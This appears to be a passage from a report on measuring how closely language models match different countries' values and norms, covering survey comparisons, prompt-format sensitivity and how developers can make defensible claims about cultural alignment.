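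Agreement with the grouping based on all six dimensions was close to chance when only a few dimensions were used, and the index rose above 0.8 as more were added. Part of that rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on all six. The dimension that helped most to recover the groupings was uncertainty avoidance for models and indulgence for people.

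The human scores showed the same pattern, so it isn't a defect of language models. A researcher can infer little about a country's other values from how individualist it is. (Each model answered for only 13 of the countries, so some of the groups in the models' results may reflect differences between models.) An audit therefore has to cover the norms that matter for the model's use.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) shows that how well models match a country's consensus depends on the topic. Pothugunta and Lalor used six prompts to steer ten models towards each of ten countries, then compared the estimated consensus answer in the models' responses to each World Values Survey question with people's consensus answer. For Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, the two matched on an average of 100% of questions about religious values, but only 25%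 of those about migration. On religion, the models also agreed with each other more than people do. Some of that extra agreement is unsurprising because five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, but a model that overstates a country's consensus will still mislead users about how freely they can disagree.

### What a community expects and what its members would do

A community's norms can also differ from what its members would choose for themselves. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries about situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal wish. Participants said what they would do, and then what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal wish over the norm.

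| Country | Would do it themselves | Consider it appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

With about 40 people per country, the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But a model that matched Brazilians' own choices would be about 12 points more permissive than what Brazilians call appropriate, while one that matched South Africans' own choices would be less permissive than what South Africans call appropriate. "Aligned with Brazilians" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether the model should match people's own choices or what they call appropriate.

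Models separated the two questions more sharply than people did. Without a persona, they chose the personal wish 32.6% of the time when asked what they would do, but only 15.3% when asked what was appropriate. Their answers about what was appropriate also varied less across personas. On average, 96.4% of a model's answers to a given item agreed, compared with 90.7% when it was asked what it would do. The persona's country had a detectable effect only on what the models would do. A model that applies local norms should behave this way, because a visitor's nationality doesn't change what the local community expects.

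Models' answers still depend on the prompt when the question is about norms. The order effects described earlier also appeared in the norm question, and switching to the shortest of five prompt formats raised agreement with people by 11.7 points, mostly by making models follow norms more often. Personas brought OLMo and Qwen closer to people's answers but moved DeepSeek further away.

People also agreed with each other least when they judged situations in their own country. A model that applies a community's norms well should therefore be able to tell a user that people in her community disagree.

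The wording of the instruction matters for the same reason. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model that the user is from a country, asking it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict such a person's answer. Most of the steering results above come from asking models to answer as a person from a country, but the daughter in Cairo who asks for advice is a user from that country.

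### When the nearest community changes

A developer often wants to identify the community that a model most resembles. Suppose communities A and B average 0.45 and 0.60 on a question about deference to parents. When the prompt names no community, the model scores 0.50 in one format and 0.58 in another, so it is closer to A in the first format and to B in the second.

The developer can accurately say that the model was closer to A on this question in the first format, but not that the model shares A's values or B's. The developer can also say that the model's default falls between the two communities, since this is true in both formats.

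Averaging over more formats wouldn't help much. The model's average is 0.54, only 0.015 above the midpoint between the communities. If scores in other formats varied as much as these two, it would take more than 50 formats to tell with 95% confidence which side of the midpoint the average is on. Users would still see one format at a time, and many would get an answer closer to the other community's.

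The developer could make a stronger claim by testing how the model responds when the prompt names a community. These results are invented, except for the figures already given.

| Community named in the prompt | First format | Second format | Community's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.58 | |
| A | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The default answer still shifts by 0.08 between formats, but the steered answers are never more than 0.03 from the right community's average. The steered answers for the two communities differ by 0.12 in one format and 0.13 in the other, or 80% and 87% of the real gap of 0.15. Even with an unstable default, the developer could now claim that, on this question and in these formats, the model gives answers close to those of whichever community the prompt names.

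The developer could extend the claim to advice by reusing the case of the daughter who wants to move to another city and placing her in each community. Readers from each community would judge whether the advice describes local expectations correctly. Some cases should concern norms not used to develop the prompt, because results on one topic are weak evidence about another. In others, the daughter should reject her community's norm, to check that the model can explain what her parents expect without telling her she must comply.

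The developer also should not choose the formats after seeing the results. Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means publishing the test plan before running the test, and red-teaming, in which others try to find cases where the result fails. The ministry could hire an outside team to look for a wording, an option order or a writing task in which the model gives B's answer after being told that it serves A.
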